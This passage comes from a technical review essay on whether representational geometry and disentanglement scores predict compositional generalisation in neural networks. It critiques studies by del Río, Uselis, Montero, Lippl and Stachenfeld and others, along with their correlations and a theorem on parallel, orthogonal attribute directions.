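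Whether geometric measures add anything to simple predictors also depends on the kind of distribution shift. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compared image networks trained with different settings. Its geometric measures predicted accuracy on new classes of object, even among networks with similar accuracy on familiar data. For corrupted versions of familiar images, accuracy on ordinary test images was the best predictor. Neither shift involves held-out combinations, but a parallelism score should also have to beat a simple baseline such as ordinary test accuracy.

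### Disentanglement rises for shape and falls for colour

Del Río and colleagues also measured disentanglement and completeness. As they added colours, both scores rose for the hidden vectors that predict shape, and so did held-out shape accuracy. They conclude that greater disentanglement and lower NMI seem to explain most of the gains.

For the vectors that predict colour, by contrast, disentanglement and completeness fell as the number of colours grew. Held-out colour accuracy still rose from 50.5% to 77.9%, even though the network had to choose among 216 colours instead of eight. If disentanglement explained the gain for shape, the gain for colour would still need another explanation.

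The fall may be a side effect of the measure. Telling eight colours apart requires only two levels each of red, green and blue, while 216 colours require six, and a network may need more dimensions to represent them. Completeness would then fall even if the network kept colour and shape perfectly separate. The missing correlation between parallelism and colour accuracy would also be useful here, because the parallelism score doesn't depend on which dimensions carry an attribute and might have tracked colour accuracy where disentanglement didn't.

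### Does geometry carry the effect of the data?

Del Río and colleagues interpret their results to mean that data with lower NMI lead to more parallel representations, which let the network generalise by analogy. They support the first step with a plot in which networks trained on lower-NMI data have higher parallelism scores. In the paper, they mostly write that the results suggest this mechanism, but in the summary in their conference slides they state it as a finding.

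The same three relationships would appear if the data affected the score and the accuracy separately, for example by reducing the noise in the hidden vectors.

If the data affected accuracy only through the parallelism score, and all the relationships were linear, the correlation between NMI and accuracy would equal the correlation between NMI and the score multiplied by the correlation between the score and accuracy. The published correlations are −0.79 for NMI and accuracy and 0.73 for the score and accuracy, so the correlation between NMI and the score would have to be −1.08, which is impossible. Sampling error, a noisy score, or the use of different sets of networks for the two figures could explain the discrepancy, but these correlations are not evidence that the measured score accounts for the data's whole effect on accuracy.

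How much the score adds to NMI depends on the correlation between the two, which del Río and colleagues don't report. The correlation between score and accuracy that remains after allowing for NMI is

(r_sa − r_sn × r_an) / √((1 − r_sn²)(1 − r_an²))

where s is the score, a is accuracy and n is NMI. If the score's correlation with NMI were −0.6, the remaining correlation would be 0.52. At −0.8 it would be 0.27, and at −0.92 it would be practically zero. Their plot shows a clear downward trend, which is compatible with any of these.

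*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example of correcting for network size. Across 52 pretrained networks, a measure of how strongly a network compresses its inputs had a correlation of −0.65 with accuracy, and −0.71 after controlling for size, so size alone doesn't explain the relationship. The paper measured ordinary accuracy, not accuracy on held-out combinations.

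A proper mediation analysis would need the NMI, number of colours, parallelism score and accuracy of every network, with repeat runs of a setting treated as one group. It should include the number of colours as a separate variable, since diversity has an effect beyond NMI, and compute the score from different inputs than the accuracy. Even then, a good result would only show that the data are consistent with the chain, because something else that correlates with the score could be affecting accuracy. Ruling that out requires an intervention on the geometry.

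A within-group analysis is simpler. The 64-colour dataset is the obvious choice, because it is the only one on which accuracy isn't close to the floor or the ceiling. The networks would have to differ in settings such as width, learning rate or amount of regularisation, while the training data stayed fixed. Retraining with new seeds wouldn't be enough, because the published standard error over three seeds is 0.6 points. That implies that networks with identical settings differ by only about one point, so a score would have very little variation to predict.

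The usual sample-size formula gives about 29 networks for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. The networks are small and del Río and colleagues have released their code, so the experiment looks feasible.

### Related experiments

No one seems to have published a replication of the parallelism correlation. The closest work is the earlier of the two studies by Uselis and colleagues, in which they trained ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, from scratch on grids of two attributes. Each attribute has n values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other attribute, so the training set covers k/n of all combinations.

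When training included less than 10% of the combinations, accuracy on the rest was at chance, and even a linear probe trained on balanced data recovered the attributes poorly. Between 25% and 75%, the probe recovered them perfectly, while the network's accuracy on new combinations reached 60% to 80%. Above 75%, the additive fit exceeded 0.8, the cosine between attributes fell below 0.1, and accuracy passed 90% on most datasets. Quadrupling the number of images without adding combinations still left accuracy drops of 60 to 80 points.

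This agrees well with del Río and colleagues on the importance of diversity, and extends the link to the additive fit and to orthogonality. A vision transformer did no better than the ResNet. But the study has the same limitation, because coverage changed along with both geometry and accuracy. The printed formula for its orthogonality measure also leaves out the absolute values, a minor problem for anyone who wants to reuse the measure.

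*Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) extended the finding about diversity to text. Earlier studies had found that transformers can use a familiar word in a new position but struggle to do this with a familiar phrase structure. Moisio and colleagues suspected that this was because the datasets contained many words but few structures. They made over a hundred variants of SCAN, an artificial language in which the network translates commands such as "look opposite left twice" into sequences of actions, and varied the number of ways to build each kind of phrase. This diversity was related to generalisation as strongly for structures as for words.

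Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, also trained transformers on SCAN. They varied the width of the networks from 8 to 64 and the share of distinct commands used in training from 4% to 80%. Both changes affect the scale of the geometry, so they made every comparison within a single network to avoid the pooling problem. They tested whether a network's geometry could predict which new commands it would get wrong.

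Their measure is closer to the cross-attribute cosine than to the parallelism score. They average the hidden vectors for each basic word, such as "jump" or "twice", over training commands that contain it. A command's interference score is high if the vector for one of its words has large absolute cosines with the vectors for the other words. They can compute the score without running the network on the new command, but they used a small sample of held-out commands to choose the layer.

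Higher interference went with more errors in all 11 networks that made enough mistakes for a reliable test, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.28. The trend generally remained among commands with the same number of basic words, though it was weaker for the shortest ones, so command length doesn't fully explain it. The network with the strongest correlation failed on 30% of new commands. Ranking those commands by interference gave an average precision of 0.46 at finding the failures, compared with 0.30 for a random ranking.

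These correlations aren't directly comparable with 0.73, because a single right or wrong answer is much noisier than a network's average accuracy. They show that geometry can help predict generalisation somewhat when the training data and the network are fixed, but the strongest accounts for only 8% of the variance in whether a command succeeds.

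## The correlation in pretrained image encoders and the theorem behind it

The evidence from small networks trained from scratch is a correlation with no theory behind it. Uselis and colleagues (2026) supply a theory by proving that, under certain conditions, probes can generalise to every new combination only if the attribute directions are exactly parallel and orthogonal. They also look for this geometry in 28 pretrained image encoders. The proof depends heavily on one strong condition, and the correlation they find in the encoders is weaker evidence than it first appears.

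### Three requirements and what they force

The theorem is about a fixed encoder and linear probes, one per attribute, trained on some of the combinations. A rule specifies which sets of combinations are allowed as training supports, and three requirements must hold for all of them. Divisibility means that every combination of answers is possible, so that some region of the representation space gets the labels "red" and "cube", another gets "green" and "cube", and likewise for every other combination. Transferability, which implies divisibility, means that the probes classify every combination correctly, including the held-out ones, whichever allowed support they are trained on. Stability means that retraining the probes on a different allowed support doesn't change the probabilities they give for any input.

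The theorem covers attributes with two values each and probes trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. If all three requirements hold, every hidden vector is an exact sum of one vector per attribute value, and each attribute's shift is perpendicular to the others. The parallelism scores and the additive fit are then 1, and the cross-attribute cosine is 0.

Uselis and colleagues state this for two rules about supports. With k two-valued attributes, there are 2^k combinations. The first rule allows any 2^(k−1) + 1 of them, just over half. The second allows only the anchor design, which consists of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. With ten attributes, a support contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations under the first rule and 11 under the second. With two attributes, both rules allow any three of the four combinations.

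### How the proof works

If a flat boundary can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points. If the space between the points of each class is filled in, this boundary cuts the shortest line between the two filled-in classes in half at right angles.

When the attributes are shape and colour and the green cylinder is held out, the red cylinder is the only cylinder left, so the shortest line must end there. Each of the four objects is the only one of its shape in one of the four supports. Stability keeps the shape boundary the same in all of them, so all four objects are equally far from it. Changing an object's colour therefore doesn't change its distance from the shape boundary. By the same argument, changing its shape doesn't change its distance from the colour boundary.

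The next step is to find the other end of the shortest line. With the green cylinder held out, the line runs from the red cylinder to some point P between the red cube and the green cube. With the green cube held out, it runs from the red cube to some point Q between the red cylinder and the green cylinder. Stability makes these two lines parallel and equally long, so P − red cylinder = red cube − Q, or

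P + Q = red cube + red cylinder

The right-hand side contains only red objects. If P were part of the way to the green cube, or Q part of the way to the green cylinder, the left-hand side would be further in the green direction than the right, as measured by the colour probe. So P has to be the red cube and Q the red cylinder.

The shape shift for red objects is therefore the shortest line between the two classes, at right angles to the boundary. The same argument for green objects gives the same line, so the two shifts are equal and the vectors are additive. Since a change of colour never moves an object towards the shape boundary, the colour shift is orthogonal to the shape shift. The published proof uses the anchor design and covers any number of attributes. The same steps work for the larger supports, because every cylinder belongs to an allowed support that also contains every cube.

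The converse also holds. If the vectors are additive and the shifts orthogonal, a difference in colour increases the distance between a cube and a cylinder, so the closest pairs are those that differ in shape alone. A support that contains one such pair for each attribute gives the right boundaries. The anchor design contains these pairs by construction. The 2^k combinations form 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in shape, so any 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations must include both members of at least one pair, which is where "just over half" comes from.

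### How much rests on stability

Transferability already excludes some non-orthogonal geometry. The slanted parallelogram used earlier is perfectly additive, with the red cube at (0, 0, 0), the red cylinder at (2, 0, 0), the green cube at (2, 3, 0) and the green cylinder at (4, 3, 0). A maximum-margin shape probe trained on three of these objects classifies the fourth correctly if it is the green cylinder or the red cube, but incorrectly if it is the green cube or the red cylinder.

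If the slant is smaller, with the green cube at (0.5, 3, 0) and the green cylinder at (2.5, 3, 0), the shape and colour probes classify all four objects correctly whichever one is missing, although the cross-attribute cosine is 0.16. Only stability rules out this arrangement, because the angle of the shape boundary changes by about 9 degrees between supports. Additivity also depends on stability. If we start with the rectangle, where the green cube is at (0, 3, 0), and raise the green cylinder from (2, 3, 0) to (2, 3, 1), the vectors are no longer additive, but the probes still make no mistakes on any support.

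An encoder can therefore have perfect held-out accuracy on every allowed support without either property. In a summary for general readers, Uselis and colleagues say an AI that generalises correctly has "essentially no choice" about its geometry. This is true only if generalising correctly includes stability, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure.

The condition has a reasonable motive. If a picture shows a cat, retraining on other data shouldn't make the probe lean towards "dog". A boundary that moves around will also pass closer to some objects, which leaves less room for noise. But these reasons don't justify requiring the probabilities to be exactly equal. Uselis and colleagues call this requirement an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work. Without an approximate version, the theorem doesn't predict how much accuracy should fall as the geometry gets slightly worse,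 which is the relationship they go on to measure.

They also point out that the theorem applies when only the probes are retrained and the encoder stays fixed. In practice, training produces the encoder once, from a single dataset. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a network trained without red cubes would put their embeddings in the right place.

It also covers only the task of naming attributes. A linear probe on perfectly additive vectors can't learn to accept red cubes and green cylinders while rejecting red cylinders and green cubes, because the two accepted scores always have the same sum as the two rejected ones. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) studies this limitation more generally and gives a theory of what simple models can learn from fixed representations with compositional structure.

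### High additivity without any encoder

The theorem assumes generalisation and derives the geometry. Uselis and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training produces the geometry without pressure to generalise. They gave each combination its own randomly initialised vector and trained these vectors directly with the probes, using no images or network. The settings had up to ten attributes with up to 96 values each. In most of them, the additive fit was at least 0.7, and the cross-attribute cosine fell as the number of attributes grew.

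They take this as a sign that standard losses favour the geometry, which seems right. But it also weakens the case for using additivity as a predictor, because this setup is a lookup table, like McCoy and colleagues' word2vec example. It can have a high additive fit on familiar combinations and no ability to generalise.

Uselis and colleagues prove that linear probes for k attributes need at least k dimensions, however many values each attribute has. For example, three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions can't hold the eight combinations of three two-valued attributes. In the same experiments, training with ordinary cross-entropy came close to this minimum, while a variant that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question needed about twice as many dimensions. Pretrained encoders have hundreds of dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions is unlikely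 to explain why they fall short of the ideal geometry on datasets with four to seven attributes.

### The survey of pretrained encoders

Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024) had compared geometry with generalisation across pretrained encoders slightly earlier, in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*. They studied CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, and found that models with more disentangled image and text representations did better on unusual pairings of attribute and object. They fed single adjectives and nouns to the text encoder. Uselis and colleagues object that this assumes a caption's vector is the sum of its words' vectors, which is part of what needs testing.

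Their own survey avoids that assumption by averaging image vectors, a method from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* by Trager and colleagues (2023). The survey covers nine generations of models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, with 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Like CLIP, SigLIP models learn from images with captions, while DINO models learn from images alone. The main datasets were PUG-Animal, dSprites and MPI3D, which has photographs of real objects that vary in seven attributes. They trained the probes on a random 10% of each dataset's combinations.

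The trained encoders' additive fit of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 means the sums miss about half of the variance. These datasets have only one picture of each combination, so differences between pictures of the same combination can't account for the missing half. In dSprites, where the attributes determine every pixel, it must come from interaction between attributes. Uselis and colleagues found that the unexplained variance was spread over many directions, with none dominant, so no single pair of attributes seems to be responsible.

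The trained encoders' cross-attribute cosine averaged 0.09 to 0.12. The values of ordered attributes tended to lie along a line or a gentle curve. In one CLIP-type encoder, a single direction captured at least 95% of the variation between the six sizes in dSprites, so one contrast vector summarises a change of size fairly well. Unordered attributes, such as the type of animal, needed more directions.

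On all three datasets, encoders with a higher additive fit had higher held-out accuracy. The flattening near the ceiling was clearest on dSprites and MPI3D. The trend persisted as the share of combinations used for training varied from 0.1% to 99.9%, and with the full set of positions in dSprites restored. It also appeared when directions from the models' own text encoders replaced the trained probes, so it doesn't depend on how the probes were trained.

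Uselis and colleagues show the relationship in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient in the text. They called the correlation "tight" in the abstract of what appears to be an earlier version, *Necessary Conditions for Compositional Generalization of Embedding Models*, but dropped the word from the later abstract. Without a coefficient, readers cannot tell whether the correlation is stronger or weaker than the 0.73 that del Río and colleagues report, or how large the typical prediction error would be.

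The survey also doesn't test the theorem directly. It used a random 10% of the combinations, which is neither of the two supports in the proof, and most of its attributes have more than two values. It trained the probes with 1,000 passes of Adam, a variant of gradient descent that doesn't necessarily approach the same maximum-margin boundary.

### How many independent models there are

The 28 encoders include several near-duplicates, such as the largest MetaCLIP 2 model at two image resolutions and one size of SigLIP 2 model at 224 and 256 pixels. Models in the same family share much of their training data and method, so they will tend to have similar fits and similar accuracies even if fit and accuracy are unrelated.

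If the correlation were 0.7, its 95% interval would run from 0.44 to 0.85 with 28 independent models, but from 0.07 to 0.93 if only the nine generations were independent. Even nine may be too high a count, since SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 build on their predecessors.

Better-trained or larger models could also have both a higher fit and higher accuracy. Uselis and colleagues don't compare the fit with simple predictors such as model size or accuracy on a standard image test. They argue that their untrained encoder, which had a low fit and low accuracy, shows that the effect is not due to size or dimension. But one untrained model shows only that training improves both quantities. It doesn't help rank the trained models, and anyone calculating a correlation coefficient from the plots should leave it out, because a single extreme point can produce most of a correlation.

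### Two summaries of the same probe scores

Restricting the additive fit to the directions the probes use creates a deeper problem. The part of each hidden vector that remains contains exactly the information in the probes' scores.

Suppose the shape probe's scores depend only on shape and the colour probe's only on colour. The list of scores is then the sum of a shape part and a colour part. The hidden vector that remains after discarding the other directions is a linear function of that list, so it is also the sum of a shape part and a colour part. The additive fit is therefore 1, even if the discarded directions contain interactions between shape and colour. Uselis and colleagues prove a closely related result for probes that give one fixed score when a value is present and another when it is absent.

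The fit in the survey therefore measures how little each probe's scores change when the other attributes change. Probes whose scores change a lot are also likely to make mistakes on new combinations, so some correlation between fit and accuracy is close to guaranteed. It is not certain, because probes can classify every combination correctly despite a poor fit, but it is much less surprising than a correlation between accuracy and something measured independently of the probes. Using the text encoder's directions doesn't solve this, because the fit and the accuracy then both depend on those directions.

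Uselis and colleagues (2025) showed what linear probes can miss by training both linear probes and small non-linear networks on the frozen vectors of four encoders, using a dataset of abstract shapes. The accuracies below are for training on 93% of the combinations.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 79% | 82% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 80% | 92% |
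| DINO ViT-Large | 86% | 95% |
| CLIP ViT-Large | 76% | 84% |

CLIP ranks last with linear probes but overtakes the ordinary ResNet-50 with non-linear ones. An additive fit based on linear probes does not capture the extra information that non-linear probes recover. If the encoders feed a larger system with further non-linear layers, their ranking by fit may not match their ranking by performance in that system.

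### What the encoders had already seen

The encoders in the survey may have seen the held-out combinations during pretraining, even though the probes were not trained on them. An encoder that had seen many red cubes could represent them correctly without being able to generalise, and its probes would still score well.

PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO came out after the original CLIP models, but this only partly addresses whether the models had seen the test combinations in training. SigLIP 2, MetaCLIP 2 and DINOv3 date from 2025, two years after PUG-Animal, so their training data could include its images. Even for the original CLIP models, the release dates exclude only the particular pictures, not the combinations they show. An elephant on a racetrack, for example, might appear in older photographs or drawings.

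Abbasi and colleagues built ImageNet-AO to address this problem. They took objects and attributes from existing datasets, generated pictures of the pairs with a text-to-image model, and filtered out known combinations. In the text-encoder experiments on this dataset, Uselis and colleagues again found that a higher fit went with higher accuracy. This is probably their best evidence about combinations that were new to the CLIP encoders, though they used all the pairs to compute both the fit and the accuracy. The untrained encoder's fit was below 0.1 on ImageNet-AO, lower than on any of the main datasets.

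Pretraining data could also affect both quantities at once. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports that CLIP handles new combinations better when the objects in them were frequent in pretraining. Frequent objects may also get cleaner vectors, which would raise the additive fit. Controlling the pretraining data would help separate these explanations. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf et al., 2025) trained CLIP models on datasets with a chosen variety of domains and chosen exposure to each class of object, and found that variety of domains was essential for generalising to new pairings of class and domain. Computing an additive fit for models like these would be a much better test than surveying released encoders.

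### Recovering the vectors from two combinations per value

The 2025 study also includes an experiment closer to a real forecast. Uselis and colleagues consider two attributes with n values each and train on only two combinations per value, or 2n of the n² combinations. They prove that these 2n combinations are enough to classify all the others if the vectors are exactly additive and the attribute vectors are independent enough for a linear probe to separate them.

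The method, which they later used for adjectives and nouns, uses one equation for each training combination. For shape and colour with three values each, the training pairs could be red cubes, green cubes, green cylinders, blue cylinders, blue spheres and red spheres. The published proof wrongly treats the 2n equations as independent, since alternately adding and subtracting them in this order gives zero. The result still holds because requiring each attribute's vectors to average zero supplies the missing condition.

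They tried this on frozen CLIP, DINO and ResNet encoders. For PUG-Animal, with 60 animals and 60 backgrounds, the support would be 120 of 3,600 combinations. Background accuracy was still above 90% for every encoder. Results on other attributes depended on the encoder, with CLIP best on colour and DINOv2 best on shape, size and orientation. No encoder was perfect on every attribute, so the additive structure is real but partial, and its strength depends on the attribute. This is another reason to distrust a single fit or accuracy figure for a whole dataset.

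This experiment builds the classifier from the training combinations and uses the others only to test it, whereas the survey's additive fit doesn't keep the two separate. But the experiment measures accuracy directly and doesn't give a score that could predict accuracy. An additive fit computed from the same few combinations would be nearly useless, because it would have 2n − 1 free vectors to match only 2n averages. With three combinations per value, n + 1 averages would be left over to check the fit.

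The same study also trained networks from scratch. When each attribute had three values and training included six of the nine combinations, these networks' accuracy on the held-out digits of a coloured-digit dataset fell by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute barely fell. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues chose each network's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test combinations.

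The vision transformers trained on the same tasks had mixed results. On coloured digits with 40% of the combinations in training, the transformer reached 71% on held-out combinations and the ResNet-50 reached 66%. On abstract shapes with 13 of every 14 combinations in training, the transformer reached 66% and the ResNet 80%. Doubling the number of training images lowered the transformer's accuracy to 57%, which agrees with del Río and colleagues' finding that more pictures of the same combinations don't help.

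Pretrained encoders did better than the network trained from scratch in every comparison, but their probes also improved as the training data covered more combinations. Pretraining therefore reduces, but does not remove, the need for diverse combinations.

### A practical diagnostic?

Uselis and colleagues conclude that the correlation between additive fit and accuracy gives "a practical diagnostic" of how well a model can handle new combinations. The diagnostic isn't very practical in its present form, because computing the fit requires labelled pictures of the held-out combinations.

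There is no threshold for a good fit either, since the ranges for trained and untrained encoders overlap. The fit rises with the share of combinations used to train the probes, because the probes determine which directions count. Uselis and colleagues report that the ranking of models stays the same as this share changes. Comparisons between encoders are therefore safer than absolute values, but only on the same dataset and split.

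The fit would be more useful if it carried over from attributes with plenty of labelled data to attributes without it. For example, one could compute the fit for shape and colour and use it to predict which encoder will do best on new combinations of animal and background. The survey already contains the data to test whether each encoder's fit on dSprites predicts its accuracy on PUG-Animal. Such predictions may be poor, because CLIP specialises in colour and DINOv2 in shape.

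## Cases where the geometry and the generalisation disagree

A classifier can fail on held-out combinations even when the attribute directions are perfectly parallel and orthogonal, and it can succeed when they are far from parallel. Both cases are easy to show with a few points, and both have occurred in trained networks.

### Perfect geometry and wrong answers

In the earlier rectangle example, the red cube is at (0, 0), the red cylinder at (2, 0), the green cube at (0, 3) and the green cylinder at (2, 3). Both parallelism scores are 1 and the attributes are orthogonal. A maximum-margin shape probe trained only on red cubes and green cylinders puts its boundary halfway between those two points, at right angles to the line that joins them. It classifies a point (x, y) as a cylinder if 2x + 3y is above 6.5. That sum is 4 for the red cylinder and 9 for the green cube, so the probe gets both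 wrong.

The probe mostly follows the attribute with the longer shift, here colour, as in the cross-condition test on the same diagonal. If the shape shift were longer, the probe would classify both held-out shapes correctly. Neither the parallelism score nor the cross-attribute cosine depends on the lengths of the shifts.

Adding one more combination to the training set fixes this. If we add green cubes, the green cube becomes the closest cube to the green cylinder, the boundary moves to x = 1, and the red cylinder falls on the correct side. Adding red cylinders instead puts the green cube on the correct side. Neither addition changes the four vectors, so every score stays the same.

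In the second example, the colour shift is (3, 3), which puts the green cube at (3, 3) and the green cylinder at (5, 3). The parallelism scores and the additive fit are still 1, but the cosine between the shape and colour directions is 0.71. We train on everything except the green cube. The closest cube and cylinder in the training data are the two red ones, so the boundary is again x = 1, and the green cube is on the cylinder side.

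The line x − y = 1 classifies all four objects correctly, but whether training finds it depends on which combination is missing. The probe learns this boundary if we hold out the green cylinder instead. The red cylinder then lies beside the segment between the two cubes, and the shortest connection from it meets that segment partway along, at (1, 1), so the boundary runs parallel to the colour shift. A linear layer that replaced x with x − y would turn this arrangement back into the rectangle, so the vectors contain all the information the probe needs.

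### Right answers from poor geometry

Without the theorem's stability condition, probes can be perfectly accurate on vectors that are far from additive. In one two-dimensional construction by Uselis and colleagues, displacing a few vectors lowers the additive fit to 0.53. Vectors have more room to depart from additivity in three dimensions, and the three-dimensional examples have fits from 0.32 to 0.83. The probes classify every combination correctly in all of these examples.

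Some of these arrangements are fragile. In another two-dimensional example, most of the vectors lie almost on a boundary, so a tiny shift in the input could change the answer. The probes also trained on the whole grid, so these examples don't involve held-out combinations.

Probes can also succeed on a held-out combination when the directions are far from parallel. Suppose we keep three corners of the rectangle, give each a third number of 0, and move the green cylinder to (2, 3, 20). The parallelism score drops to 0.10 for shape and 0.15 for colour. If we hold out the green cylinder, all the training vectors have 0 as their third number, so maximum-margin probes give that number no weight and get both the shape and the colour of the green cylinder right. If we hold out the red cube instead, the shape probe gets it wrong, even though the four vectors and their scores are the same.

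### What later layers can do with it

A linear probe is also a poor stand-in for the rest of a network, which has non-linear layers. Suppose the two green objects trade places, so that the green cube is at (2, 3) and the green cylinder at (0, 3). The shape shift is now (2, 0) for red and (−2, 0) for green. The parallelism score is −1, the lowest possible, and no flat boundary separates the cubes from the cylinders. But two simple units can do it:

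a = max(0, x − y) and b = max(0, y − x − 1)

Their sum is 0 for both cubes and 2 for both cylinders. If the layer also passes on y, its output is the original rectangle.

However, the unit b is active only for the green cylinder, so a network that never saw green cylinders would have had no reason to learn b unless other objects required the same computation. Non-linear layers can make good use of attribute directions that are not parallel, but for a held-out combination they probably need to have learned the correction from other objects.

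Uselis and colleagues allow only a linear classifier as the final step, because a flexible enough one could memorise the answer for every combination and make almost any encoder look compositional.

### Disentangled models that fail on new combinations

Before anyone computed parallelism scores for transformers, researchers had a similar hope about disentanglement, that a network that stores shape and position separately should be able to recombine them. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* with variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a few numbers and redraw it from them. They varied how strongly training pushed the networks to keep attributes separate, and measured the separation with Eastwood and Williams's score.

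The easier test left out one of 243 small blocks of combinations, each defined by all five attributes, such as ellipses of a certain size and rotation in the bottom-right corner. Every model succeeded, however entangled its vectors were. The harder test left out all squares in the right half of the picture, and every model failed, regardless of its degree of disentanglement. The more disentangled models drew the most similar shape that had appeared in that position in training, while the entangled ones tended to draw a blob.

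In the most telling result, Montero and colleagues gave a network the true attribute values as input, so its representation was perfectly disentangled by construction, but the network still couldn't draw the missing squares.

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, found the same failure in an even simpler task. A network received two separately coded coordinates and had to draw a single bright spot at that position. The training data included every horizontal and every vertical coordinate, but no spots in the middle of the picture. When the network was asked for a spot in the middle, it drew several, roughly a superposition of training pictures that shared one coordinate with the requested spot. A score computed on the input would have been perfect, but the two coordinates became more entangled from layer to layer.

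In these two cases, the failure arose after the clean representation. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) showed that it can also arise before it. Montero, Bowers and colleagues trained models that typically scored above 0.95 for disentanglement on familiar combinations, but the models represented many held-out pictures in the wrong place, often on top of familiar combinations. This also happened when they trained the encoder directly to output the attribute values. McCoy and colleagues' lookup table illustrates the same failure, which a score computed only on familiar combinations would miss.

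The same kind of model succeeded when the two attributes affected separate parts of the picture, such as floor colour and wall colour, because it could learn each attribute from its own set of pixels. Shape and position are much harder because they jointly determine the same pixels. A high score for floor and wall colour is therefore weak evidence that even the same network will generalise to unseen combinations of shape and position.

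None of these networks was a transformer, and their results didn't settle the question. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) tested Slot Attention, a model that uses attention to divide a picture into objects and represents each separately. On held-out combinations of shape and colour, its error in redrawing pictures rose only from 1.6 to 9.8, while an ordinary autoencoder's rose from 19 to 180. The redrawn pictures look right when the error is below about 20.

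They then trained a simplified version on shapes made of five squares, leaving out half the rotations of four of the twelve shapes. It redrew the held-out combinations well, but a linear classifier reading shape from its vectors was only 49.9% accurate on them, compared with 97.7% on familiar combinations. The network's decoder could evidently use information that the classifier couldn't. They ran most of these tests with only one random seed, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

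Camposampiero and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed, which seems fair. In their account, some studies find that disentanglement helps generalisation in particular settings, and others find no necessary connection between the two.

### Languages invented by networks

Researchers studying emergent languages have had a similar dispute. In a typical experiment, one network sees an object and sends a string of symbols to a second network, which has to identify the object. The networks develop this code during training. Researchers often measure how compositional the code is by its topographic similarity, which is the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are.

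*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that codes with low compositionality scores could still describe new attribute combinations well. Because some of the scores depended on how many messages were possible, the researchers computed the correlations separately for each experimental setting, which avoids the pooling problem that affects the 0.73 correlation for transformers. They concluded that compositionality wasn't necessary for generalisation, although its strictest form, in which each position in the message stands for one attribute, seemed to be sufficient.

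*Emergent Communication* (2022) found no correlation between gains in generalisation and gains in topographic similarity when it used images instead of lists of attributes. But *On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (2023) found that the two were correlated in 30 pairs of networks that communicated about attributes. Topographic similarity correlated with generalisation more strongly than ordinary validation accuracy did, even though validation accuracy's correlations were about 0.75. The 2023 paper agrees with the argument of Auersperger and Pecina (2022) that the link appears when the dataset is large enough.

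Whether a compositionality score tracked generalisation depended on the inputs and perhaps on the amount of data. I expect parallelism scores to be similarly inconsistent as predictors of generalisation.

 

### What sums can and cannot compute

A network with ideal vectors can also fail because the task is unsuitable. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse models with a fixed representation and a trained linear readout. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many attribute values the inputs share. If the two attributes are shape and colour, each input's vector then has a part for the shape, a part for the colour and a part for their combination.

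The readout can use all three parts on training combinations, so it can learn any task on them. On a held-out combination, it has learned nothing about the third part, so its answer is a value for the shape plus a value for the colour. With more than two attributes, it can also add values for any partial combinations that appeared in training.

A readout that sums one value per item can generalise to unseen combinations when the task is adding two numbers or judging which of two items ranks higher, since the ranking depends on one item's rank minus the other's. It can't generalise when the task is deciding whether two items belong to the same group. If A and B are in one group and C and D in another, the readout has to accept A with B and C with D, but reject A with D and C with B. No sum of values can do this, for the same reason that none can accept red cubes and green cylinders while rejecting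 red cylinders and green cubes.

Even on suitable tasks, the readout partly memorises. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In their example, a model learns to add numbers from −4 to 4, but the training data include only pairs that contain a 0. It learns these perfectly and then underestimates all the other sums by the same factor. We can rewrite their formula for this factor in terms of the representation's parallelism score ρ:

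factor = pρ / (1 + (p − 1)ρ)

Here p is the number of values that occur in training with every possible partner. In the example, p is 1 and ρ is two-thirds, so the factor is two-thirds and the model answers 4 when the sum is 6. The factor increases with both ρ and p. When ρ is 0.3, for example, the factor is 0.3 if p is 1 and 0.68 if p is 5. If the task is only to say whether the sum is positive, any ρ above zero gives perfect held-out accuracy, because shrinking a number doesn't change its sign.

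In a third task, the context determines which of two features matters. When the training data left out the largest block of feature combinations, the context alone predicted the answer in two-thirds of the training cases, and the models used this shortcut. Depending on the details of the representation, they got either all or none of the held-out cases right.

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on image versions of these tasks. The networks also underestimated held-out sums, and did worse than chance on the hardest version of the context task. The theory doesn't give exact predictions for such networks, but it explains their typical mistakes well.

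### Predicting success from training coverage

If the training combinations matter this much, they might predict success without any geometry. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) develop this idea, which they call coverage, for transformers in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Their basic task has three input tokens. One random table maps the first two tokens to an intermediate value, and a second maps that value and the third token to the answer. The network is trained only on inputs and answers.

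Two opening pairs count as interchangeable if, in the training data, they always lead to the same answer when followed by the same third token. An unseen input is covered if swapping interchangeable pairs turns it into a training input. The strength of the evidence, k, is the number of shared contexts in which the pairs agreed. Coverage and k can both be computed from the dataset before training.

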